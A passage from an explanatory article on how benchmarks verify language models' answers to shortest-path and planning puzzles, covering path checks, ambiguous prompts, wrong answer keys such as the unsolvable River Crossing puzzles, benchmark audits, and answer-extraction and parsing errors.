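```
row = 1, column = 1
total = number in the starting cell
for each move in the model's route:
    if the move is "right": column = column + 1
    otherwise, if it is "down": row = row + 1
    otherwise: reject
    if (row, column) is outside the grid: reject
    total = total + number in (row, column)
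if (row, column) is not the finish: reject
if total > optimum: reject
if total < optimum: stop and report a bug in the solver
accept
```

Both optimal routes through the example grid pass. The diagonal route fails at its second move, and a route that stops early fails because its last cell is not the finish. The verifier still needs the optimum from dynamic programming.

A path check can reveal a bug in the reference solver, which a value match cannot. If the reference were the faulty solver's 15, a value match would reject a reply of 11, and nobody would notice the error. A path check would follow the model's route, find that it is legal and totals 11, and so prove that 15 is not the optimum. This works only if some model beats the reference. If the stored optimum were too low, say 10, the check would reject every route, and the only warning would be that no model ever solved the puzzle.

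A verifier can also require both a route and a total. For their layered graphs, Alberghi and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it met four conditions:

- The path is possible, with a link between each point and the next.
- It has the expected length, which is the number of layers in the graph.
- The declared cost is minimal, according to a DP solver.
- The declared cost agrees with the path.

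Any path with the minimum cost could pass. On the running grid, the expected length is five cells, and each condition catches an error that the other three would miss:

| Cells the model lists | Declared total | What is wrong | Value match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3, 3, 2 | 11 | The route jumps from the 1 in the top row to the 3 in the middle row, and later skips a cell | accepts |
| 2, 3, 5, 1 | 11 | The route stops one cell before the finish | accepts |
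| 2, 3, 5, 1, 2 | 13 | The route is legal but not optimal | rejects |
| 2, 3, 5, 1, 2 | 11 | The route really totals 13 | accepts |

A checker that requires both the correct total and an optimal route will fail a model that finds an optimal route but adds it up incorrectly, which may be stricter than intended. If the test is meant to measure whether a model can find the best route, the checker can compute the total itself and ignore the model's total. If the puzzle asks for the total, a wrong total is a wrong answer, and the route is evidence that the model did not guess.

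Asking for a route also creates more chances for error in writing out the answer. On Project Euler's 80-by-80 grid, a route has 158 moves, and one slip loses all the credit, whereas the total is a single number. Comparing totals can therefore be the better choice for very long routes, as long as the totals vary too much to guess. For short and medium routes, checking the path is the safer default.

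### Scoring legality and optimality separately

A path check can fail a route for breaking the rules or for being too long, and a single score hides which of these happened. Li and colleagues report three ratios, each as a share of all test cases. A route is *compliant* if it runs continuously from the start to the destination. It is *feasible* if it also avoids every obstacle, and *optimal* if it is also as short as the route found by Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard closest-first method. With the plainest prompt on 10-by-10 maps, four of the models scored as follows:

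| Model | Compliant (%) | Feasible (%) | Optimal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 48 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67 | 48 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98 | 63 | 45 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100 | 76 | 63 |

These models are long out of date, but their scores show what the separate ratios add. Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3 have the same optimal ratio for different reasons. Every reply from Qwen2.5-7B was a continuous route, but about half of them ran through an obstacle. A third of DeepSeek-V3's replies were not continuous routes between the right points. The optimal ratio alone would also rank Qwen2.5-7B slightly above Qwen2.5-32B, although the larger model found an obstacle-free route much more often.

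Much of GPT-4 Turbo's 13-point gap between its feasible and optimal ratios may come from grading it on something it was not asked to do. The plain prompt asks for a continuous route that avoids the obstacles, but does not say that the route should be the shortest. With another prompt, which asks for the shortest route and describes Dijkstra's algorithm, the gap was only 2 points, with a feasible ratio of 78 per cent and an optimal ratio of 76 per cent. The description of the algorithm may have helped, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of asking for the shortest route.

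Elmahallawy and Eldawy also separate the two questions when testing their driving-route planner, CRAFT. Their main test has 1,000 requests. With GPT-4.1 as the language model, CRAFT answered 934 correctly, including 48 that had no valid route and for which it returned none. A returned route counted as correct if it met every constraint, whether or not it was the best one.

The average gap between the correct routes and the brute-force optima was between 0.10 and 2.21 per cent on the four kinds of request for the shortest or fastest route, depending on the kind of request and the language model. It ranged from 1.40 to 14.98 per cent on requests to visit as many places as possible in a limited time.

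These averages do not show how many routes exact-answer grading would accept. An average gap of 1 per cent could mean that every route was 1 per cent too long, or that one route in twenty was 20 per cent too long and the rest were optimal. Exact-answer grading would score the first case zero and the second 95 per cent. Elmahallawy and Eldawy also report that CRAFT returned the best route for up to 88 per cent of requests, but they counted a route as best if it was at least as good as the routes from two rival systems, and they credited every system that tied.

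### Plan validators, special judges and reference plans

Checking a solution against the rules is an old idea in automated planning, the branch of AI in which programs search for sequences of actions. A planning problem states each action's effects and its preconditions, which must hold before the action. A *plan validator* starts from the initial state, checks each action's preconditions in turn, applies its effects, and tests whether the goal holds at the end. It can accept two delivery plans that load the same parcels in different orders. The path check above is a small plan validator. The precondition of "right" is that there is a cell to the right, and its effect is to move there.

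Organisers of programming contests have the same problem when a task has several valid outputs. Comparing a contestant's output with the jury's file would reject valid answers, so the jury writes a *special judge*, a program that tests the output against the rules of the task. For a shortest-route task, the program follows the contestant's route to check that it is legal, then compares its length with the length of the jury's route. If the contestant's route is legal and shorter, the jury's answer is wrong.

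Both methods need rules that a program can apply. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on requests such as working out a restaurant bill from photographs. The model replies with a plan for using a set of software tools. The benchmark does not define preconditions and effects for the tools, so a plan validator has no rules to apply. Instead, another language model judges each plan, using a reference plan as a guide.

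Sun and colleagues marked plans by hand and found that, in one set of 267 correct plans, 54 took a different approach from the reference. A verifier that accepted only the reference plan would have rejected all 54, a false-negative rate of at least 20 per cent. Literal text matching would probably have done much worse, because two plans can follow the same steps in different words.

The main judge, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with the human verdict on 92.6 per cent of the 54 alternatives and 98.1 per cent of the 213 plans that followed the reference, wrongly rejecting four plans in each group. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern, wrongly rejecting two alternatives and 21 plans that followed the reference. These results don't clearly show that judges are harder on unfamiliar plans, and with only 54 alternatives, a few verdicts make a large difference to that group's percentages.

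The reference plan was still useful. Over a larger set of 720 plans, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the human verdict 92.2 per cent of the time with the reference and 80.8 per cent without it. In a separate test where each tool had a price, Sun and colleagues told the judge to give full marks to a valid plan that was cheaper than the reference. They used the reference as evidence of what a good plan looks like, not as an answer to match.

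### Making the answer unique

A puzzle's author can keep the simple comparison against a stored path by making sure that only one route is correct, but every way of doing this changes the puzzle.

One way to get a single correct path is to add a tie-breaking rule. The puzzle might ask for the optimal route that comes first alphabetically, with D for down and R for right. DDRR comes before RDDR, so it becomes the only correct answer for the example grid. An easy mistake is to have the solver trace the route back from the finish and choose "down" at every tie. At the middle of the bottom row, it then picks the cell above and returns RDDR. To return DDRR, the solver has to choose "down" at ties while working forward from the start, using a table of the best totals from each cell to the finish.

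The rule also requires the model to establish that no other optimal route comes earlier in alphabetical order than the one it found. On a grid of equal cells, however, the rule lets the model write nine Ds followed by nine Rs without comparing any routes.

Another way is to keep only puzzles with one optimal route, which a program can identify by counting optimal routes as it fills in the table. The running grid has more than one, but it would have only one if the 3 in the bottom left corner were a 4. *SPaRC*, a collection of path puzzles on small grids, stores the number of solutions with each puzzle. One record lists a single solution, a path of 20 points. Comparing answers with that stored path cannot reject a valid alternative, because the puzzle has no other solution.

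The remaining puzzles, however, are no longer typical. Open mazes with equal step costs nearly always have ties for the best path, so the filter would remove most of them and keep mazes whose walls leave only one best path. A model's score on those mazes may not predict its score on the rest.

The author can also make ties rare by drawing the numbers from a wider range. In a 2-by-2 grid, the two routes tie only if the top right and bottom left cells hold the same number. This happens in one grid in nine with numbers from 1 to 9, and in one in a thousand with numbers from 1 to 1,000.

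The *isolation lemma* extends this to larger grids. For any cell except the start and finish, if the rest of the grid is fixed, the best route through that cell and the best route avoiding it can tie for at most one value of the cell. If the generator is equally likely to pick each number from 1 to N, the chance that it picks that value is at most 1/N. When a grid has two optimal routes, some cell is on one but not the other, and that cell must have such a tie. A 10-by-10 grid has 98 cells besides the start and finish, so the chance that it has more than one optimal route is at most 98/N.

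The chance is below 1 per cent with numbers up to 10,000, but the formula gives no guarantee with numbers up to 9. However, using the larger numbers means that a model working by hand must add nineteen numbers of up to five digits for each route it considers, so more of its failures will come from arithmetic and fewer from choosing the wrong route.

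## What if the question can be read in more than one way?

Suppose the prompt for the running grid is only "Find the cheapest path from the top left corner to the bottom right corner, and give its cost." The reference answer is still 11, but a careful reader could get other numbers.

| Reading | Numbers on a best route | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Moves right and down, every cell counts | 2, 1, 5, 1, 2 | 11 |
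| Moves right and down, the start is free | 2, 1, 5, 1, 2 | 9 |
| Diagonal moves too, every cell counts | 2, 3, 1, 2 | 8 |
| Diagonal moves too, the start is free | 2, 3, 1, 2 | 6 |

It is reasonable to leave out the starting cell's number if a cell's number counts only when the route enters that cell. "How many steps does the route take?" is also ambiguous, because the route makes 4 moves and visits 5 cells.

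The programmer chose one of these readings when writing the solver, perhaps without noticing, and the solver computes the correct answer for that reading. The proof by induction, the check on the finished table and a full list of the routes would all confirm 11. None of them tests the wording of the prompt, so they cannot show whether 11 answers the question as worded. A model that treats the start as free then scores zero on nearly every puzzle, just as it would if it could not find routes at all.

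Asking for the route solves part of the problem. Leaving the starting cell out of the total lowers every total on this grid by 2, so the best routes stay the same and a path check accepts them. Allowing diagonal moves changes which route is best, so a path check would reject a model's answer for breaking a rule that the prompt never stated.

Some ambiguities change the answer only on certain grids. "Move to a neighbouring cell" might allow moves up and left as well as right and down. On the running grid the optimum is 11 either way, so an author who tested the prompt there would not notice the ambiguity. On the 3-by-5 grid used earlier to break the old solver, the answer is 15 if only moves right and down are allowed, and 11 if all four directions are.

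### Wrong keys and puzzles without a solution

Even a clear question can have a wrong reference answer. In a generated puzzle, the cause is usually a solver bug. An easy mistake in the grid program is to store a total of 0 for the cells just outside the grid. This lets a route begin anywhere along the top row or left column, so the solver returns 3 + 1 + 2 = 6. The last reading in the table above also gives 6, so you can't tell from a model's disagreement with the key whether ambiguous wording or a solver bug caused it.

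In a hand-made benchmark, the mistake is in an answer a person wrote or copied. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad problems. The problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The answer key lists four pairs, all using numbers no larger than 3. But m = 9 and n = 2 also work, since mn − 1 is 17 and m² + n² is 85, which is 5 × 17. A short program would have found this pair.

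A puzzle may also have no solution, for instance if walls cut off the finish. This is a fault only if the prompt assumes that a solution exists. Reasoning Gym's shortest-path task avoids this fault by letting the model answer "infeasible". An Omni-MATH problem without such an option asked for the perimeter of a figure but left out the figure. GPT-5 replied that the figure was missing, and the grader marked it wrong because the answer in the key was 23.

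### The impossible river crossings

The best-known case of unsolvable puzzles comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025). It tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle. Accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. In one of them, River Crossing, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat held two people for puzzles with two or three pairs, and three people for puzzles with more.

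Six or more pairs cannot cross with a boat that holds three. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out in the same month that Apple had scored models as failing on these unsolvable puzzles. However, according to The Decoder, the comment's author, Alex Lawsen, said that he had meant it as a joke and that it was full of errors.

On this point, however, it was right, and the limit was already known. *LLM+AL* (2025) quotes John McCarthy's 1998 list of variations on a related puzzle, in which cannibals may never outnumber missionaries on either bank. With a boat for three, five of each can cross but six cannot. *River Crossing Problems* (2018) states the same limit as a proposition. The limit also applies to Apple's version, where any actor who is with agents must have their own agent there. Actors therefore never outnumber the agents they are with, so a solution for six pairs would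 also get six missionaries and six cannibals across, which is impossible.

A program can prove that such a puzzle has no solution by exploring every position that can be reached from the start. *River Crossing Problems* counts 26 legal positions for four missionaries, four cannibals and a boat that holds two. Only 11 of them, including the start, can be reached, and the finish is not among them.

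Apple's verifier did not need such a search because it was a simulator that, like a plan validator, only checked the model's moves and whether everybody had crossed. A solver would have found no solution for six pairs, and somebody would probably have asked why. A simulator rejects every reply to an impossible puzzle, so the puzzle looks exactly like one that is too hard for the models.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs, explaining that these need a boat for four, which changes the puzzle's structure and makes it less suitable for testing planning. In their reply, they do not say that the original puzzles were unsolvable. They argue that the main finding survives because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. This is a fair defence of the claim that those models failed early, since three pairs can cross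 in a boat for two. But the results for six or more pairs were never evidence about the models.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test using only solvable puzzles, with ten attempts at each. The model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with four and five pairs and a boat for three, which is close to the limit of what is solvable. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty. The comparison with Apple's results is loose, because Apple tested other models.

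The comment also found that Apple's prompt for Blocks World, a puzzle about restacking blocks, asked for the minimum sequence of moves, while the simulator accepted any sequence that reached the goal. A nearly minimal sequence can be found quickly, but finding the minimum is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large cases. A model that followed the instruction may therefore have done much more work than the grading required. The revised prompt asks only for "the sequence of moves". In GridRoute, the check is stricter than the instruction, because the plain prompt never asks for the shortest route.

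A later paper, *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), extends Apple's method of generating River Crossing puzzles. Its preliminary analysis showed that puzzles with a two-person boat can be solved with up to three pairs, those with a three-person boat with up to five, and those with a four-person boat at every size tested.

### How common are these faults?

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks whose questions and answer keys people wrote or collected from exams and software projects. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, recorded which of several dozen models answered each question correctly and looked for suspicious patterns. If a benchmark's average score is a good summary of ability, models that get one question right should also tend to do better on the others. A question is worth checking if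 the models that get it right tend to do worse on the rest.

A wrong answer key can make success on one puzzle correlate with failure on the rest of the test. Suppose the key for one grid is 15, the total a greedy solver finds, but the correct answer is 11. Weak models that always step to the neighbour with the lower value get credit, and strong models that find 11 do not.

For each of nine benchmarks, experts reviewed the 50 questions with the most suspicious correlations. In the worst benchmark, 42 of those 50 had real flaws, which gives the paper's headline figure of "up to 84%". *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), overstates this figure by presenting it as the result across all nine benchmarks.

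Such faults can change rankings. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place after a revision. However, Truong and colleagues also count a correct answer in an unexpected format as a fault, and such cases made up over nine-tenths of the faults in a sample of 100 GSM8K questions. DeepSeek-R1's original low ranking may therefore have had little to do with bad questions.

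The method needs many different models, because similar models make similar mistakes and can hide a fault in a question. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. A sound question can also look suspicious if it tests a different skill from the other questions.

In a larger audit, reported in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It read each task's instructions, files and grading rules, and cited evidence for any fault it reported. It found major faults, the kind that make a task unsolvable, in 25.7 per cent of tasks, and only minor ones in another 15.1 per cent.

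Mathematics had the lowest rate of the nine fields, 13.2 per cent, which Wang and colleagues associate with numerical answers and simple grading. But 65 per cent of the major faults in mathematics were in the instructions. Wang and colleagues found that unclear instructions are the main problem when a program grades by exact comparison. Path-optimisation tasks are graded the same way, so their wording probably deserves at least as much review as their code.

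The overall rate is probably too high. When people checked 56 of the major findings, they fully confirmed 73 per cent and at least partly confirmed 91 per cent. If the 73 per cent figure held everywhere, the share of tasks with major faults would be nearer 19 per cent, though the sample came from only 12 benchmarks. The inspector also missed faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had separately fixed 21 problems, and an audit that also had access to records of models' attempts found 14 of them.

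Careful human review misses faults too, as SWE-bench Verified shows. In this benchmark, models repair real software, and the repairs are graded by running tests. To build it in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them.

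In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. In one of these tasks, the tests covered three bugs but the description covered only one.

OpenAI had picked tasks that a model often failed, so the rate for all 500 is surely lower than 59.4 per cent. It is at least 16 per cent, because the 82 faulty tasks found among the 138 make up that share of the 500. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark both because of the faulty tests and because some of the answers were in models' training data. One sign of the training problem was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. Its working for one of them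 included a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention, and correctly placed that parameter in a later release of the software.

### Auditing generated puzzles

No audit of comparable size seems to exist for procedurally generated puzzles. The closest substitutes are the re-examination of Apple's four puzzles and the filters that some developers apply to their own work, such as the one behind the *RESYN* grid puzzle. That filter also removed environments whose difficulty settings did not work, so its results don't give a rate of wrong or ambiguous questions. Figures from hand-made benchmarks are also a poor guide, because the faults are distributed differently.

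All the puzzles from an environment share any fault in its template or solver, so a suite of 400 environments needs only 400 careful readings, far fewer than Wang and colleagues' 34,285 tasks. Unsolvable puzzles are an exception because they may appear only at some settings. For example, River Crossing with a three-person boat can be solved only with up to five pairs, so a reviewer who checked only the easy settings would have approved it.

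Correlations between questions would not reveal a vague template either. If the prompt does not say whether the start counts, models that count it pass nearly every puzzle and models that leave it out fail nearly every one. Results are then highly correlated across puzzles, which makes the benchmark look consistent.

### Finding and repairing the faults

The cheapest repair is to write out every convention. For the running grid, the prompt could say:

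```
Start in the top left cell and finish in the bottom right cell.
Each move goes one cell right or one cell down.
The total is the sum of all cells visited, including the
start and the finish. Report the lowest possible total.
```

A worked example helps because readers can test their interpretation against it. The likely misreadings have to give different answers from the intended reading on that example. The running grid would rule out a free start and diagonal moves, but not moves up and to the left.

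A question's author can state only the conventions they know they are using. Wang and colleagues observe that experts are the least likely to spell out their assumptions, because they take them for granted. Someone other than the author therefore has to try the question.

One way to check for ambiguity is to have two people write solvers from the prompt alone, without seeing the original program or each other's, and then run all three programs on thousands of puzzles. Any disagreement points to a bug or an ambiguity, and the pattern often shows which. If two programs' answers always differ by the number in the starting cell, one of them leaves that cell out of the total.

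Writing a solver also forces a person to settle questions that a reader can overlook. A mathematician went through Omni-MATH twice looking for unsolvable problems and other defects. Ballon and colleagues then had two mathematicians examine 100 GPT-5 answers that two automatic graders disagreed on. The benchmark was at fault in 14 cases. Eleven had wrong or incomplete answer keys, and three were badly posed problems whose ambiguity became clear only when somebody tried to solve them.

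Agreement between the solvers is weaker evidence if the programmers who wrote them have similar backgrounds. Two programmers who have practised on Project Euler may both count the starting cell out of habit, and their programs will then share a convention that isn't in the prompt.

Brute force, which lists every route and takes the lowest total, is a good test of the code. It would expose the solver that returns 6 on its first grid. A computer can list the 48,620 routes through a 10-by-10 grid almost instantly, but there are about 40 million routes through a 15-by-15 grid and about 35 billion through a 20-by-20 grid, so the method soon becomes impractical.

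Some bugs appear only beyond that size. Suppose the programmer stores 99 for the cells outside the grid, intending it to be too large for any route to use. With numbers from 1 to 9, the total along the edge of a 10-by-10 grid never exceeds 90, so the solver is always right. On an 80-by-80 grid filled with 5s, the true optimum is 795, but the solver returns 499 because entering from outside at a far corner adds less to the total than walking there. Requiring the solver to produce a route as well would catch the error at any size, because no legal route totals 499. But a brute-force program written by the same programmer will be based on the same reading of the question, so it cannot reveal an ambiguity.

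Finally, the author can run several strong models and review every puzzle on which they agree with one another but not with the answer key. Their agreement is evidence because a puzzle usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so models that make independent mistakes seldom reach the same number.

An invented example shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose 1 per cent of keys are wrong, three models are each right 90 per cent of the time, and each wrong answer has a one-in-ten chance of matching another model's wrong answer. If the models' errors are independent, all three give the same wrong answer on about 1 puzzle in 100,000, and all three give the right answer against a wrong key on about 700 in 100,000. So in this example, when all three agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key is almost certainly wrong.

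Now suppose that similar training leads all three models to overlook the same rule on 5 per cent of puzzles. This happens about seven times as often as all three giving the right answer when the key is wrong, so the key is right in roughly seven out of eight disagreements. Nobody usually knows how independent the models' errors are, so their agreement should lead to a review, not an automatic change of the key.

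A reviewer can often prove that a path puzzle's answer key is wrong by finding a legal route better than the one in the key. But if the models read the question differently from its author, no program can decide which reading is right. The author has to choose a meaning and rewrite the prompt, and the models' shared reading is at least a sign that other readers will take it the same way.

Reviewing disagreements misses cases where models match a wrong answer key, either because they make the same mistake as the solver or because they have seen the answer. It also misses unsolvable puzzles if the models' failed attempts all differ, so an author should separately examine any setting where every model scores zero.

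Repairs need checking too. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) audited 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that earlier repairs had fixed the problems they targeted but added new ones, including questions with several correct answers. With a generated puzzle, the author can rerun the independent solvers and the brute-force comparison after every change to the prompt or the code.

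## How can a correct answer be misread?

Suppose a model solves the running grid and ends its reply like this:

```
The cheapest route is right, down, down, right, with a total of 11.
The next best route costs 13.
```

The answer is correct, but the verifier still has to find it in this text, remove stray characters, parse what is left into a number or a route, and compare the result with the reference. A mistake at any step can cause the verifier to reject a correct answer. In this case, a verifier that takes the last number in the text extracts 13 and rejects the reply.

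### Finding the answer

Graders often take the last number in a reply as the answer, because models usually put their conclusion at the end. This rule works poorly for path puzzles, where replies contain many other numbers, such as cell values, partial sums and the totals of rejected routes.

The choice of extraction rule can change which model looks best. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, applied five extraction rules to the replies of five reasoning models on a multiple-choice exam. The smallest of three Qwen3 models ranked first under one strict rule and third under a looser version of it. Another rule took the last single capital letter in the reply, which in one case was "C", a unit of measurement in the text of the answer.

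The extraction code can also look for the answer in a different place from the one the prompt specifies. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. In one task, the prompt asked for the answer on the last line, but the code took the last answer-like string anywhere in the reply. The two rules gave different results on 30.4 per cent of the replies in which at least one of them found an answer.

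Sometimes a benchmark's output limits prevent a model from giving its answer. One of the audited benchmarks stopped each model at its first line break. Qwen3.6 begins with reasoning and reached a line break before it had answered, so its replies were empty. Letting it finish, and removing the reasoning before extracting the answer, raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. Another benchmark allowed only five tokens (the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time), but the service running GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16. Every request therefore failed, and the benchmark graded the error messages. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3 per cent because some letters in those messages happened to match the answer key. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4 per cent.

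Length limits also affect grading during training. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training one model with an initial limit of about 8,000 tokens. About 40 per cent of the early replies exceeded the limit and scored zero, including any that would have reached the right answer.

An extraction rule can hide the fact that a reply is unfinished by finding an answer in it. Jo and colleagues found that a rule that takes the last capital letter as the answer returned a letter for about 96 per cent of the replies in which Qwen3-8B had not finished reasoning. On a path puzzle, the last number in such a reply might be a partial sum. The verifier should record that the reply has no answer.

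Jo and colleagues suggest showing the model its own reply, followed by the word "Answer:", and letting it write a short final answer. This raised accuracy by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best extraction rule for each model. However, the new answer sometimes differs from the one the model had already stated, so the method doesn't always just extract the answer.

### Cleaning and parsing

Suppose the verifier has found "11." at the end of a sentence. If it compares text, "11." does not match "11". If it passes the text to Python's `int()`, the full stop causes an error.

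Larger totals may be written with thousands separators. A pattern that matches only unbroken digits finds two numbers in "1,204", and the last one is 204. Deleting all commas fixes this, but if a model lists the cells on its route as "2,1,5,1,2", they become the single number 21512.

A grader can misread a correct answer because languages write numbers differently. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the extraction code from a widely used version of MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in several languages. The code deletes commas, takes the last number after the word for "answer", and drops any zeros at the end of a decimal. If a French reply gives "2.000", meaning two thousand, the code treats it as a decimal and returns 2. The code also ignores minus signs, so on a grid with negative numbers it would read a total of −3 as 3.

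GPT-5 originally scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English, which made it seem much worse at mathematics in French. Reading the French numbers in its answers correctly raised its French score by about 10 points, and correcting faulty questions added another 8.4. The remaining gap was 1.2 points, or three questions.

Routes have a parsing problem of their own when the model gives them as coordinates. Suppose a model answers the running grid with the optimal route down, down, right, right, and writes each cell as row, then column:

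(1,1), (2,1), (3,1), (3,2), (3,3)

A verifier that reads coordinates as column, then row, interprets one optimal route as the top row followed by the right-hand side. That route is legal but totals 15, above the minimum of 11, so the verifier rejects the answer. It also rejects the other optimal route, which it reads as down, right, right, down, for a total of 18. If a model instead gives the route that totals 15 or the one that totals 18, which is the worst in the grid, the verifier swaps the coordinates, computes a total of 11, and gives the wrong answer full credit.

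Confusion over whether coordinates start at 0 or 1 causes similar trouble. *SKYLENAGE Technical Report* (2025) includes a maze whose exit is in row 2, column 7, which is (1,6) if counting starts at 0. It lists confusion between the two systems as an error that moves the exit and makes paths invalid. Models may still make this error when the prompt states the convention. *SPaRC* examined 48 puzzles on which a reasoning model had drawn a connected path but broken one of the puzzle's other rules. In 26 of them, the model had misread the grid or its coordinates. These are the model's own mistakes, but they affect the grade more when the verifier relies on coordinates.

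### Testing verifiers with rewritten answers

To measure such errors, someone normally has to decide which rejected answers were correct. In a September 2026 audit, *Where the Verifier Fails*, Esther Xin avoided this by starting from answers known to be correct and rewriting them in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. If a verifier rejects the rewritten answer, it has certainly made a mistake. She also made changes that always make the answer wrong, such as adding 1 to a number.

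Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 answers, most of them from public mathematics datasets, and collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers. She counted a rejection as a fault only if the verifier's stated scope includes that kind of answer. Two of the verifiers are settings of the same program, Math-Verify. Its default setting reads LaTeX, the standard notation for typesetting mathematics.

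| Verifier | Returned a verdict (%) | Accepted the rewritten answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math text comparison | 100 | 95.2 |
| Three-stage check (text, number, algebra) | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 100 | 79.9 |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 100 | 53.8 |

Each verifier's rate covers only the forms it claims to handle, which ranged from 22,953 to 31,266 rewrites, so Xin is not quite right to describe this spread as the result on identical inputs. The two Math-Verify settings give a clearer comparison because both were tested on the same 31,266 rewrites, and they disagreed on 49.9 per cent of them. A benchmark score can therefore depend heavily on a setting that may go unreported.

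Spaces, line breaks and punctuation accounted for 93.0 per cent of the failures of Math-Verify's LaTeX setting. For example, it accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. That share partly reflects the choice of tests, because about half of the rewrites were of this kind. The verifier rejected 37.2 per cent of those rewrites, a rate that does not depend on their share of the tests.

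The audit shows which answer forms a verifier can't handle, and the verifier's developers can fix most of these failures with a few lines of code. Neither figure predicts how many points a real model would lose, because Xin did not test replies from models, and models add stray line breaks less often than her program did.

### When there is no verdict

The three-stage check in the table never rejected a correct answer, but it returned no verdict on 12.7 per cent of the rewrites because it crashed or could not parse them. It needs a better parser. The text comparison always returned a verdict, and all of its failures were wrong rejections, so it needs a better test of whether two answers are equal.

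Recording a crash as a rejection can also make a verifier look better than it is. A program that crashed on every wrong answer would seem to have caught them all. Xin therefore reports separately how often each verifier returned a verdict.

Leaving out missing verdicts can distort a score even more. In one of the benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited, the program could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies, and both were correct. The benchmark excluded unreadable replies, so Gemma-4 scored 100 per cent. Counting them as wrong would have given it 0.2 per cent. When the researchers reran the model with a standardised prompt and a better way of reading answers, it scored 70.9 per cent.

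A path puzzle's verifier should distinguish a wrong route from a reply with no readable route. In GridRoute, Li and colleagues treat an empty path as a separate type of failure from a path that hits an obstacle or leaves the map.

### Comparing totals exactly

The three-stage check also accepted some wrong answers. Its second stage treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 1 part in 10,000. This *relative tolerance* allows for rounding in decimals, but it grows with the size of the number. If the correct answer is 100, the tolerance is 0.01 and 101 fails, but if the correct answer is 10,000, the tolerance is 1 and 10,001 passes.

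Xin's tests show this jump. The program rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct number was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more. Over all 1,287 tests, it accepted 16.0 per cent. That average is a poor guide to the error on any particular benchmark, because the error depends entirely on how large the answers are.

This matters for path puzzles because an addition error often leaves a total only slightly wrong. On a 3-by-3 grid with numbers from 1 to 9, no total can exceed 45, so a developer who tested the verifier there would never see the fault. But numbers can be drawn from 1 to 10,000 to make ties rare, and totals on a 10-by-10 grid are then usually in the tens of thousands. If the optimum is 50,000, the verifier accepts any total from 49,995 to 50,005.

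The verifier should compare whole-number totals exactly, with no tolerance. If the puzzle uses prices with two decimal places, the program can count in hundredths so that every total is a whole number.

### How often verifiers reject real replies

Three studies from 2025 looked at replies that models had actually written. All three concern mathematics, where one answer can take many forms.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based verifiers, which use hand-written rules to decide whether two answers are equal. They took 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, collected two replies to each question, and used GPT-4o to label them. Its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. About 99 per cent or more of the answers each verifier accepted were correct. The verifiers' weakness was *recall*, the share of correct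 answers they accepted.

The paper's detailed results show that the simplest verifier, which mostly compares text, had an average recall of 86 per cent, meaning that it rejected about one correct answer in seven. The other two averaged 92 and 93 per cent, though the paper gives 86 per cent as the verifiers' average. These figures all come from one strong model's replies. Recall was higher for weaker models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the fact that only strong models solve the problems with complicated answers. In one example, a verifier rejected 45° because the reference was π/4, the same angle in radians.

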